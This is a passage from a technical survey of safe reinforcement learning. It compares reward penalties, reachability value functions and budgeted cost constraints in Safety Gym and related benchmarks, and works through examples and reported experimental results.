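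Adding a bonus b to every reward outside U lowers the bound on C by b, because it raises r_max by b and leaves r_max − r_min unchanged. For the car, the condition becomes C > 0.49 − b. With a bonus of 0.5, C could be zero, and ending the episode at a collision would be enough. The same calculation applies to the shifted rewards that Martin and colleagues studied. Lowering all the rewards by 1 raises the bound on C by 1.

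The experiments compared SMBPO with six other methods. Two are versions of MBPO, which is the same algorithm with C set to zero; one of them restores the bonus. The other four learn without a model of the environment. They estimate the risk of a violation separately and use the estimate to penalise or reject risky actions, to switch to a recovery policy, or to adjust the weight on safety during training. Thomas and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and plotted the return against the total number of violations during training. They report that SMBPO earned similar or better returns than the four model-free methods with far fewer violations. MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations.

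The comparison with MBPO is the most informative because the penalty is the only difference. The gap between SMBPO and the other four methods could have several causes. A method without a model usually needs more real experience to learn, and therefore more real falls. Thomas and colleagues also chose settings in which these methods discounted future risk by a factor of 0.5 or 0.6 per step. At 0.6, a fall ten steps away has a weight of 0.006, while SMBPO simulates all ten steps. The experiments therefore support combining the penalty with a model, but do not show how the penalty would perform without one.

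Thomas and colleagues also fixed C at several values instead of calculating it. With larger values, the agent had substantially fewer violations but learned the task more slowly, because it avoided exploring states where it was close to falling. A designer can therefore reduce violations further by setting C above the bound. SMBPO reduced violations during training but did not eliminate them, because the guarantee covers only the best policy for the modified task.

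The half-cheetah violates its safety condition when its head touches the ground. This is easy to test, but it is only a proxy for flipping over. The test misses a somersault that ends with the half-cheetah on its feet, and it counts a stumble as a violation if the head brushes the ground. A larger penalty would not close these specification gaps, because it would make the agent avoid head contact more strictly without making somersaults any less likely. To rule out somersaults, a designer could add a limit on the torso's angle. If the concern is damage, the force on the head would be a better measure than contact.

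### The smallest penalty that is enough

The bound in SMBPO ignores randomness and depends on a horizon that the designer may not know. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (*ROSARL*, 2023) look for the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe in a stochastic environment. They consider undiscounted tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state, and they call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

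In the simplest example, each move gives a reward of −1. One action takes the agent straight into the unsafe state, and another leads to the goal in two moves. If entering the unsafe state is penalised no more than any other move, the agent goes there, because a total reward of −1 is better than −2. The penalty must be greater than 2 for the agent to choose the goal. Randomness can increase the penalty required, because an agent that may get stuck on the way to the goal has more reason to end the task quickly by entering the unsafe state.

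Two quantities determine the penalty. The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end of the task, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability, here κ, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. It is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of a safe ending, leaving out changes that make no difference. It equals 1 when nothing is random and approaches 0 as chance takes over. With rewards between R_min and R_max, the threshold for the reward on entering an unsafe state is

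R̄ = min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / κ}.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues call this threshold the Minmax penalty. Suppose a car loses 1 point per step until it arrives, and the slowest policy that is certain to finish takes 600 steps. The threshold is −600 if nothing is random and −6,000 if κ is 0.1. SMBPO's bound does not grow with the length of the journey, because a discount factor of 0.99 makes all future steps together worth at most 100 undiscounted steps.

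They prove that any reward below the threshold makes the best policy safe, whatever the rewards for the task. They also state that any reward above it makes the best policy unsafe, but this cannot be true of every task. If the safest route also earns the most, the agent will take it even with no penalty. In their example, some milder penalties also produced safe policies. The threshold is better understood as a penalty that is sufficient in the worst case.

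Calculating D and κ exactly would require knowing how every policy behaves, so the practical algorithm estimates the penalty as it learns, and the designer only has to mark the unsafe states. The algorithm records the lowest and highest values the agent has assigned to any state and uses the difference as the penalty, treating κ as 1. In a random environment, accidents lower the agent's value estimates, which gradually increases the penalty.

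Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tried this in a small grid with a lava square, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Over 70 runs, fixed penalties that were too small led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty was a good compromise. When they increased the randomness, the algorithm learned a larger penalty, but the failure rate still rose because the agent started next to the lava and could not always avoid it. A policy can therefore meet their definition of safety and still fail often.

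Another experiment used a navigation task from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robots and hazards, changed so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Over ten runs, a standard algorithm and two that limit expected cost all learned to collect reward quickly but collided often. With the learned penalty, the standard algorithm had far fewer collisions and a lower return. The −1 was clearly too small to discourage collisions in this task, though a designer could have noticed that and increased the penalty by hand. In a simpler task with one large pillar, the learned penalty worked about equally well at three levels of randomness.

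The method treats all unsafe states as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest that future work weight the penalty differently for different unsafe states.

### Replacing the label with a distance

A yes-or-no label also does not record how severe a collision is. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second when it first detects the pedestrian, 20 metres ahead. It cannot stop in time, but braking would reduce the impact speed from 20 to about 14 metres per second. With C at the bound, braking improves the agent's discounted return only from about −35.2 to −34.0, and only because it delays the collision by two steps.

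The main alternative is to specify how far each state is from a violation. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from the front of the car to the pedestrian, counted as negative once the car has passed the point where the pedestrian stands. This is a signed distance, and U consists of the states where ℓ is below zero. The value of a state is then the smallest distance that the best policy can maintain from now on. In the form given in *CrossSafe* (2026), it satisfies

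V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)},

where the maximum is over the actions and s′ is the next state. The agent's worst future moment is either the present one or the worst moment after the best action it can take now. No rewards are added up, so a large reward cannot compensate for a collision.

The car's best action is to brake, and V = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the pedestrian. At top speed, V is 10 at a distance of 50 metres, 0 at 40 metres and −10 at 30 metres. A V of −10 means the car needs ten more metres to stop than it has. The irrecoverable states are those where ℓ is still positive but V is negative.

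Applying the equation repeatedly finds these states without anyone specifying H*. V starts equal to ℓ everywhere, so the state at top speed and 30 metres has a value of 30. Each application accounts for one more future step. After 10 applications the value is 12.5, after 20 it is 0, and after 40 it reaches −10 and stops changing. A designer can then, without choosing a penalty, let an ordinary policy drive while V is comfortably above zero and switch to the braking policy when V gets close to zero.

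Control engineers have long calculated such values under the name Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, usually on a grid that covers every combination of the state variables. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) describes this as practical for up to about five variables. With 100 grid points per variable, five variables give ten billion points. Reinforcement learning could estimate V from samples instead, but the equation has false solutions. If V is −1,000 in every state, the equation holds, because −1,000 is always the smaller of the two numbers. A learning algorithm that reached this solution would treat failure as unavoidable from every state, and its updates would leave the values unchanged.

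Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, removed the false solutions by adding a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)}.

One can read this as a process that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, and when it stops, only the present distance counts. Each update now multiplies any error by at most γ, so there is only one solution and the learning algorithm can approach it from any starting point. Fisac and colleagues checked the results against exact solutions for small problems and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

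Discounting also moves the boundary of the safe set. For the car at top speed with γ = 0.99, the discounted value is about d − 35, so it is positive at 37 metres even though the car can no longer stop in time. If the car braked only when this value reached zero, at 35 metres, it would hit the pedestrian at about 7 metres per second. With γ = 0.999 the boundary is at about 39.5 metres, and it approaches 40 as γ approaches 1, so designers usually raise γ gradually during training.

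Hsu and colleagues avoid the optimistic error in a related problem, in which the agent must reach a target as well as avoid U. Designers often want a target too, because a car could avoid U for ever by staying parked. Hsu and colleagues prove that, whatever γ is, the states their discounted version classifies as successful never include one from which the agent would fail. This guarantee applies to the exact solution, which a neural network only approximates, so they treat the learned policy as untrusted and have a separate supervisor check its plans.

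More recently, *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation that leaves the boundary unchanged, and reports close agreement with exact solutions in numerical tests. Learning V still takes a lot of data. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, identifies this as a problem when the agent must stay safe while learning and can make only a limited number of attempts.

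### Late warnings on a humanoid robot

Even with a correct equation, learning can be too slow to be useful in complicated systems, because each update of the discounted equation carries information about danger back by only one step, from s′ to s. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, measured the effect on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 joints and other degrees of freedom. They trained a walking policy and then learned the value of each state under that policy. A negative value (positive in their sign convention) therefore means that this policy will fail, although a better one might recover.

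Their alternative looks ahead a random number of steps, 100 on average in the main version, and records the worst moment that actually occurred. It uses the existing estimate for what comes after those steps only some of the time, and less often the further it looks ahead. They compared this with the one-step method of Fisac and colleagues on level ground, on rough ground and with balls flying at the robot, using two measures. Warning time is the interval between the first warning and the violation, as a percentage of the longest possible interval. Missed danger is the percentage of states labelled safe among those that later led to a violation.

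| Task | Warning time, one-step | Warning time, multi-step | Missed danger, one-step | Missed danger, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level ground, simulated | 22.05% | 99.98% | 49.31% | 0.21% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 21.94% | 97.92% | 59.68% | 6.49% |
| Flying balls, simulated | 22.61% | 99.40% | 60.47% | 6.12% |
| Level ground, real robot | 62.07% | 80.91% | 45.21% | 20.31% |
| Flying balls, real robot | 13.52% | 73.59% | 72.20% | 30.54% |

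In simulation, the one-step method missed about half or more of the dangerous states. Discounting was probably not the main cause, because when Chen and colleagues reduced their own method to a single step, without the discount factor γ, the warning time on level ground was still only 26 per cent. Longer training might improve the one-step results, since the information eventually reaches earlier states.

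Chen and colleagues trained the multi-step method entirely in simulation. On the real robot, it was better than the one-step method but still missed between a fifth and a third of the dangerous states. On level ground, a version that looked only two steps ahead on average gave slightly earlier warnings than the main version, perhaps because noisy sensors make a real robot's distant future hard to predict. The labels are also imperfect, because Chen and colleagues assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of a recording would remain safe.

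The distance can also leave out what the designer cares about. In the car example, a more negative value means a faster collision only because ℓ continues to fall after contact. The policy that maximises V therefore brakes hard even when it cannot avoid the pedestrian. In the task with flying balls, ℓ includes the distance to the ball before contact, but at contact it jumps to a fixed value whatever the ball's speed. The robot's balance signal, much like the Hopper's rule, uses the height and angle of its body and does not measure how hard the robot lands.

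## A separate cost signal with a budget in Safety Gym

In Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, the designer sets a budget for unsafe behaviour, and the training algorithm looks for a penalty that keeps the agent within it. A designer who penalises unsafe states directly has to work out how large the penalty should be. Ray and colleagues built the suite to encourage researchers to adopt the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as the standard way to specify safety.

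### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym runs on MuJoCo, the same physics engine as the Hopper, and comes with three robots. Point moves in a plane and can turn or drive forwards and backwards. Car steers by turning its two driven wheels at different speeds. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so its agent must first learn to walk.

Each robot can do three tasks. In Goal, it has to reach a marked spot, and a new spot appears elsewhere each time it succeeds. In Button, it has to press the highlighted button among several. In Push, it has to push a box to a marked spot. The robot earns reward for each success and a bonus for moving in the right direction. Five kinds of object can make this unsafe:

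| Element | What it is | What the robot must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Circles on the ground with no physical substance | Enter them |
| Vases | Small, movable blocks that stand for fragile objects | Touch or move them |
| Pillars | Rigid, fixed obstacles | Touch them |
| Buttons | The buttons of the Button task | Press the wrong one |
| Gremlins | Objects that move around | Touch them |

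Level 0 of each task has none of these elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. Combining three robots, three tasks and levels 1 and 2 gives 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random for every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

At every step the environment returns the reward and, separately, a cost for each kind of element. By default each one is an indicator cost. The environment also returns a combined cost, which can be either the sum of the separate costs or a single indicator. Ray and colleagues use the single indicator in their experiments:

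c = 1 if at least one of the separate costs is above 0, and c = 0 otherwise.

Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, even if the robot hits something, so a collision does not cut off later reward the way a fall does in the Hopper task.

Ray and colleagues leave the choice of budget to the human designer and do not include one in Safety Gym. In their own experiments they set it at 25 per episode, which allows the robot to be in violation 2.5 per cent of the time on average. They treat the number as a setting of the experiment and do not derive it from any level of harm. It has nevertheless become customary. *SGPC* (2026), which proposes a new training method, uses 25 as the default for all eight of its tasks, though it also tries 15 and 5. Achiam (2021), one of the creators of Safety Gym, used higher budgets of 50 and 200 for some of the harder tasks in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety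 in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A budget of 200 lets the robot spend a fifth of each episode in violation.

### Reasons for keeping the cost separate

Ray and colleagues mainly argue that nobody can calculate the right penalty from the level of safety they want. The designer has to pick a number, train an agent and look at the result. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which presents another algorithm for constrained problems, makes the same argument. Thomas and colleagues later calculated a sufficient penalty, but for an agent that must never enter an unsafe state in a world without randomness. Their formula does not give the penalty that leads to an average of 25 unsafe steps.

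OpenAI's announcement of the suite, *Safety Gym* (2019), explains the point with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car will accept the collisions. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

A budget has an advantage over a reward penalty when it counts something people already measure. A designer can look up how often human drivers crash, but not how many points of reward to deduct for a crash. Safety Gym's budget, however, counts unsafe steps rather than collisions. Twenty-five unsafe steps could be 25 brief collisions or one contact that lasts 25 steps, so the designer cannot work out a collision rate from the budget.

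Ray and colleagues also argue that a fixed penalty, even a correct one, does nothing to keep the agent safe while it is still learning. They write that constraints solve this problem too, but their measure of success is lenient. They regard a training run as approximately within budget if no more than 2.5% of the agent's steps are unsafe. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run that meets this standard can contain 250,000 unsafe steps. The researchers also concede that standard algorithms that don't store past experience must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

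With a penalty in the reward, the agent gains from every reduction in cost, however low the cost already is. Ray and colleagues argue that beyond some point, less cost generally no longer makes a system usefully safer, and that the budget marks this point. They prefer constraints to multi-objective reinforcement learning for the same reason, since there the agent balances several rewards without a standard threshold for any of them. The argument works for quantities such as motor temperature, because a motor that is cool enough gains little from running cooler. It works less well for collisions. A robot that touches vases for 25 steps per episode would be safer if it touched them for 5, but once it is within budget it has no incentive to improve. If touching a few more vases earns reward, it has an incentive to use up the rest of the budget.

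The paper's conjecture that a prohibition carries over between tasks more easily than a reward also has some merit. If a new task gives ten times as much reward, a penalty has to rise about tenfold to have the same effect, while a budget of 25 unsafe steps means the same as before. But the suite's Button task is a counterexample, because pressing a button earns reward while it is highlighted and incurs a cost while it is not. A cost function learned with one target would therefore be wrong for the next, unless it also took the current target as an input.

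### The objection that constraints only move the problem

One of Safety Gym's tasks supports the critics who say that constraints only move the problem of stating what one wants. Level 1 of the Goal task, called Goal1, contains a vase that the robot can hit without incurring any cost. If the designer wants the vase to stay intact, a better algorithm for constrained RL will not help.

Ray and colleagues suggest learning the cost function from human data, but this would protect the vase only if the people who supplied the data had seen robots knock it over and objected. Ray and colleagues also expect a specification to be easier to learn when it is divided into things to do and things to avoid, but they did not test this and left it to future work.

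Achiam gives a stronger defence in his thesis. He points out that in nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineering, people list the hazards, write a requirement for each and check that the system meets it. He thinks some researchers have concluded too quickly that explicit specifications are hopeless because they are hard to write. A separate cost fits this engineering practice because a reviewer can read what it includes. The Goal1 code in *Task Example*, part of the documentation for Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, leaves the vase out of the cost with a single setting, `is_constrained=False`, on the line that creates it. Someone checking the code against a list of hazards would find the omission in minutes. The critics are right that the designer still has to decide what to include in a constraint, but an omission is easier to find there than in a reward that mixes everything together.

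### The case for a single reward

Other researchers deny that safety needs its own signal. They start from the reward hypothesis, which holds that reward functions can describe "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", as Ray and colleagues quote from Sutton and Barto's textbook. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton go further in *Reward is Enough*. According to Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) in *Scalar reward is not enough*, they argue that maximising reward is sufficient to underpin all intelligence, natural and artificial, and that the reward can be a single number.

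On this view, safety is one of several things that an agent can have more or less of. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) uses the example of a taxi that has to trade off safety, punctuality and energy use. Writing the exchange rates between these goals into the reward leads to consistent choices, whereas a budget treats an average of 24.9 unsafe steps as acceptable and 25.1 as a failure. This position can also accommodate many goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which argues against the reward hypothesis, accepts that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, and that the state can include whatever makes their weights change.

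But some constrained goals have no equivalent in a single reward. With a budget of 0.005, the warehouse robot's best policy is to toss a coin each shift to decide whether to take the short cut. No penalty in the reward makes that policy the only optimal one. With a penalty below 50 the robot always takes the short cut, above 50 it never does, and at exactly 50 all policies are equally good. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* states the general result that the optimal policies for a constrained goal may all be random, while a single reward always has an optimal policy without randomness.

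A defender of the single reward could use this example to argue against the budget. The designer with the budget of 0.005 prefers never taking the short cut to always taking it, because always taking it breaks the budget, but prefers the coin toss to both. This violates the independence axiom of decision theory, by which anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer B to a coin toss between them. The defender seems to be right about a robot working near people, because it is odd to want the robot to take the short cut half the time if it is too dangerous to take.

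The designer still has to find out that the penalty must be above 50. Vamplew and colleagues object to relying on a single reward for a different reason. They think that using one to build artificial general intelligence would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour, even if it can produce intelligent behaviour, so they argue for several explicit objectives.

### How the Lagrangian method finds the penalty

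The two approaches are closer in practice than the argument suggests. The usual algorithm for a constrained problem gives the agent a single reward at any one time and keeps changing the penalty in it. This is the Lagrangian method, which solves

maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where J(π) is the expected return, C(π) the expected cost and d the budget. The multiplier λ is the penalty for one unit of cost. While λ stays fixed, the agent simply maximises its return minus λ for every unsafe step. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

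λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where C is now the average cost in that batch and η is a learning rate. The penalty rises when the agent is over budget and falls when it is under. It never drops below zero, because a negative penalty would reward the agent for being unsafe.

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses a budget of 25 and a learning rate of 0.035 in tasks modelled on Safety Gym. With those two values and some invented costs, training might begin like this:

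| Round | λ during the round | Average cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75 | +1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 55 | +1.05 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 30 | +0.175 | 2.975 |
| 4 | 2.975 | 15 | −0.35 | 2.625 |
| 5 | 2.625 | 12 | −0.455 | 2.17 |

Suppose the robot gains 2.5 points by clipping the edge of a hazard circle, which takes one unsafe step. This is worthwhile in rounds 1 and 2, when the penalty is below 2.5, but not in rounds 3 to 5. It becomes worthwhile again in round 6, when the penalty falls to 2.17.

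The method tends to swing back and forth in this way because λ reacts late, as it adds up past violations. In round 4 the robot is already well under budget, but the penalty is at its highest. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes unsafe behaviour while the multiplier is small and excessive caution once it has grown. Its method adds a correction that applies only while the agent is over budget. It is gentler where a small change to the policy has a large effect on the cost, so the agent is less likely to overshoot. An earlier remedy in Achiam's thesis, the PID Lagrangian method, borrows from industrial controllers and responds to the size of the current violation and how fast the cost is changing, as well as to past violations.

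Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and three co-authors published in 2017, applies the budget at each update, without first needing a penalty to build up. Among the policies it predicts will stay within budget, it looks for the one that should earn the most reward. If the current cost is 24 and a change would add 3, CPO rules that change out. It considers only policies close to the current one, because its predictions come from data that the current policy collected. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) write in *GUARD*, a later benchmark, that CPO has a theoretical limit on how far it can exceed the budget, while the Lagrangian version of a similar algorithm has no such guarantee. But the practical version of CPO relies on approximations of the return and the cost, which can be wrong.

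### Results in 2019 and since

Ray and colleagues compared the two approaches on all 18 constrained tasks, with three training runs per task. They also trained PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore the cost, and scaled all the results so that PPO scores 1. The violation score measures how far the average cost is above the budget of 25. For example, if PPO had a cost of 75 on a task, a violation score of 0.026 would mean a cost of 26.3. The cost rate covers all of training, not just the final policy.

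| Algorithm | Violation | Cost rate in training | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.094 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.784 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.24 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.331 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the budget but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but removed only about 40 per cent of the excess cost. This contradicted the earlier paper on CPO, which Achiam also co-wrote. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They tuned each algorithm by hand and warn that better settings may exist.

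The average also hides PPO-Lagrangian's complete failure with Doggo, where it earned 0.0, compared with 0.348 with Point and 0.373 with Car. Unconstrained PPO learned to control the four-legged robot, so the task was not impossible. CPO's violation score with Doggo was 1.065, slightly worse than that of unconstrained PPO. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the budget above any agent that exceeds it, so a Doggo that stays within the budget but reaches no goals ranks above one that reaches many goals at a cost of 26.

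Researchers now mostly use the successor, Safety-Gymnasium, which rebuilt the original tasks on newer software and added others. Some of the additions set a speed limit for walking robots such as the Hopper. Belouadah and colleagues tested 12 algorithms on nine of its tasks, with five runs each and a budget of 25. These are the results of three of the algorithms on the four navigation tasks:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: return | Cost | CPO: return | Cost | CSPO: return | Cost |
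|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.78 | 22.0 | 22.58 | 26.9 | 23.79 | 23.7 |
| PointButton | 9.05 | 24.1 | 7.02 | 25.0 | 10.15 | 24.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.70 | 26.8 | 26.67 | 27.4 | 27.11 | 24.0 |
| CarButton | 0.52 | 25.8 | 0.85 | 33.3 | 0.70 | 23.4 |

CPO still exceeds the budget on three of the four tasks, but by much less than in the 2019 figures, and PPO-Lagrangian now earns about as much reward as CPO. Different software and tuning could explain both changes. Only CSPO stays within budget on all four tasks, and its developers ran the comparison. On CarButton, all three algorithms earn almost no reward, so CSPO's cost of 23.4 there comes from a robot that rarely presses the right button.

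Other recent results are mixed. *SteinGate* (2026), which also promotes its own method, reports that Lagrangian methods stayed above the limit for long periods, and that CPO was close to or above it on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. *CRAX* (2026), a separate benchmark with the same limit of 25, found that PPO-Lagrangian was the only baseline to meet every limit on its second and third levels. The purpose of *CRAX* is to provide test environments, so there was less incentive to make the Lagrangian baseline look weak. A carefully tuned Lagrangian method probably ends up near the budget, but an untuned one may not.

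Some of the remaining violations in both families may occur because agents underestimate costs. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the costs that agents predicted with the true averages over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low with both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method. This happens because an agent trying to reduce its cost picks the action with the lowest estimate, which is often too low by chance. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four, so the agent expects a cost of 9 on average and gets 10. Gao and colleagues correct for this by storing unsafe states the agent has visited and adding an extra cost to states that resemble them.

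### What the cost does not count

All of these results use the suite's own definition of cost. Ray and colleagues report that the robot can hit the vase in Goal1 and a pillar in Push1 without incurring a cost, but they do not explain either choice. The suite's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, kept the vase. Its agent receives 16 distance readings in the version of Goal without obstacles and 48 in Goal1, enough for one set each for the goal, the hazards and the vase. The agent can therefore detect the vase, but its only reason to avoid it is to save time. It could knock the vase over in every episode and still have a cost of zero, and the suite has no hidden score, like those in some gridworld tests, to record the damage. Vases do incur a cost in Goal2, so an agent that learned to hit them in Goal1 would have to unlearn that habit.

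The single indicator also counts each unsafe step only once, however many violations occur in it. Suppose that a robot in the Button task takes 20 steps to cross a hazard circle, and that a gremlin is in contact with it for 10 steps. If the contact happens outside the circle, the total cost is 30, which is over the budget. If it happens inside, the total is 20, because those steps have already been counted. Adding up the separate costs would give 30 in both cases. A designer could also give each kind of hazard its own budget, since the environment reports the costs separately, but Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* mentions that the ordinary Lagrangian method can become unstable with several constraints.

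The cost also does not depend on how hard the robot hits something. A graze and a crash both add 1 per step, so only the duration of contact matters. A car that hits a pillar at full speed and bounces off after two steps has a cost of 2, while one that scrapes gently along it for 30 steps has a cost of 30. An agent that has to choose between them will prefer the crash. Speed also lowers the cost of crossing a hazard circle, because a robot that moves twice as fast spends half as many steps inside it.

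Achiam describes an engineering practice in which risk combines how severe an incident is with how often it happens, but the indicator records only the number of unsafe steps. He calls the hazards in Safety Gym "crude representations" of those in robotics, and considers the suite useful for testing whether a learning method works, but not for judging whether a system is safe to deploy.

Ubisoft defends indicator costs as easier to specify, because the designer only has to say whether an event has occurred. They also make the budget easy to understand as a share of the episode. A designer could keep these advantages and still distinguish a crash from a graze by adding a second indicator, with a much smaller budget, for contact above a certain force. Safety-Gymnasium lets users change the cost formula in this way. However, the threshold would be only as reliable as the simulated forces, and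 Zhao and colleagues criticise the original Safety Gym for "naive contact dynamics", in which objects do not bounce off each other realistically.

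## What different constraints allow at the same hazard

A limit on average cost, like Safety Gym's 25 unsafe steps per episode, doesn't restrict how those steps are distributed across episodes. Suppose a robot works in episodes of 1,000 steps and incurs an indicator cost of 1 for every step inside a hazard zone. Under policy A, it spends 25 steps in the zone in every episode. Under policy B, it stays out of the zone in 39 of every 40 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the other one inside. Both policies average 25 unsafe steps per episode, so both meet the limit.

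Which policy is safer depends on the hazard. If the zone is a hot floor that the robot can tolerate for 100 steps, A does no damage, while B ruins a robot every 40 episodes on average. If entering the zone sets off an alarm that empties the building, A sets it off in every episode and B in one out of 40. A designer can express this difference by choosing among the forms of constraint that Wachi and colleagues review, without changing the zone or the cost. In this table, N is the number of steps in the zone during an episode and cₜ is the cost at step t.

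| Constraint | In symbols | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 25 | E[N] ≤ 25 | Passes | Passes |
| Chance of any violation at most 5% | P(N ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05 | Fails (100%) | Passes (2.5%) |
| Expected cost at each step at most 0.025 | E[cₜ] ≤ 0.025 for every t | Depends on timing | Passes |
| Total cost at most 25 with probability 1 | P(N ≤ 25) = 1 | Passes | Fails |
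| No violation at any step | P(cₜ = 0) = 1 for every t | Fails | Fails |

The limit on expected cost at each step applies 1,000 times per episode, but each time it limits an average over episodes. B passes because it has a 1 in 40 chance of being in the zone at any given step. A passes if its timing varies so that every step is equally likely to be unsafe, but it fails if it always crosses the zone at steps 100 to 124, because the expected cost at those steps is then 1.

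### The chance of a violation and the expected count

The probability of any violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. N is a whole number, so it is at least 1 if there is a violation and 0 if there is none. The indicator 𝟙(N ≥ 1) therefore never exceeds N, and averaging both over all episodes gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

The gap between the two sides depends on how long violations last:

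E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × (average N in episodes with a violation).

The expected count is 1 × 25 for A and 0.025 × 1,000 for B. A designer who wants at most a 5 per cent chance of a violation can therefore set the budget for the expected count at 0.05, but this rejects B, which has a violation in only 2.5 per cent of episodes. A policy that enters the zone that often would meet the budget only if it stayed there for no more than two steps on average. A budget of 1 or more does not limit the probability of a violation, so a policy can meet Safety Gym's budget of 25 and still have a violation in every episode.

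If the episode ends at the first violation, N can only be 0 or 1, and the two sides are equal. The expected count is then 1 for A and 0.025 for B, so a budget of 0.05 rejects A and accepts B, as the 5 per cent limit does. To avoid the extra penalty that comes with termination, the designer can let the episode continue and count only the first violation, as long as the state records whether one has occurred. The robot then has no reason to leave the zone once it has entered. Any limit on the chance of a violation has this weakness, because an episode with one unsafe step counts the same as an episode with 1,000.

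*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that limiting the probability directly gives a better trade-off between reward and safety than limiting a cumulative cost. This makes sense because the direct limit does not exclude policies like B. But training with the direct limit is harder, because the agent learns only whether the whole episode was safe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends a training method to such limits and gives the number of episodes needed for its guarantee. For a 5 per cent limit, an accuracy of one percentage point and a 5 per cent risk of error at each update, the formula gives a minimum of 79,000 episodes per update. The researchers used a practical version of the method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they acknowledge that this version does not meet all the assumptions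 of the theory.

Guarantees that hold "with high probability" can also mislead. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm tries keeps its expected cost within budget. The probability refers to the randomness of learning. B would satisfy such a guarantee and still exceed the budget by 975 steps in one episode out of 40.

### What discounting does to a cost

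Many researchers discount the cost the same way as the reward. At γ = 0.99, a violation at the start of the episode has a weight of 1, and one at step 500 has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. About 150 violations at step 500 therefore count as much as one at the start.

A's discounted cost is 22.2 if it takes its 25 unsafe steps at the start of the episode and 0.15 if it waits until step 500. B's is 2.5, because a whole episode in the zone has a discounted cost of 100. If the designer applies the budget of 25 to the discounted total, the robot can stay out of the zone for the first 138 steps and spend the other 862 inside. The designer could lower the budget to 2.5, the average discounted total for 25 violations spread evenly over the episode, but the robot could still spend the last 633 steps inside after staying out for 367.

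*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) explains that a discounted total is equivalent to an ordinary total over an episode of random length. With γ = 0.99, the episode has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each step and lasts 100 steps on average. A discounted constraint therefore suits a robot that might stop work at any moment, but not one that always works for 1,000 steps.

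Researchers often discount costs during training but report undiscounted totals. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) did this in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, with tasks of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25. Value estimates trained this way give little weight to costs 500 steps ahead, although the final score counts them in full.

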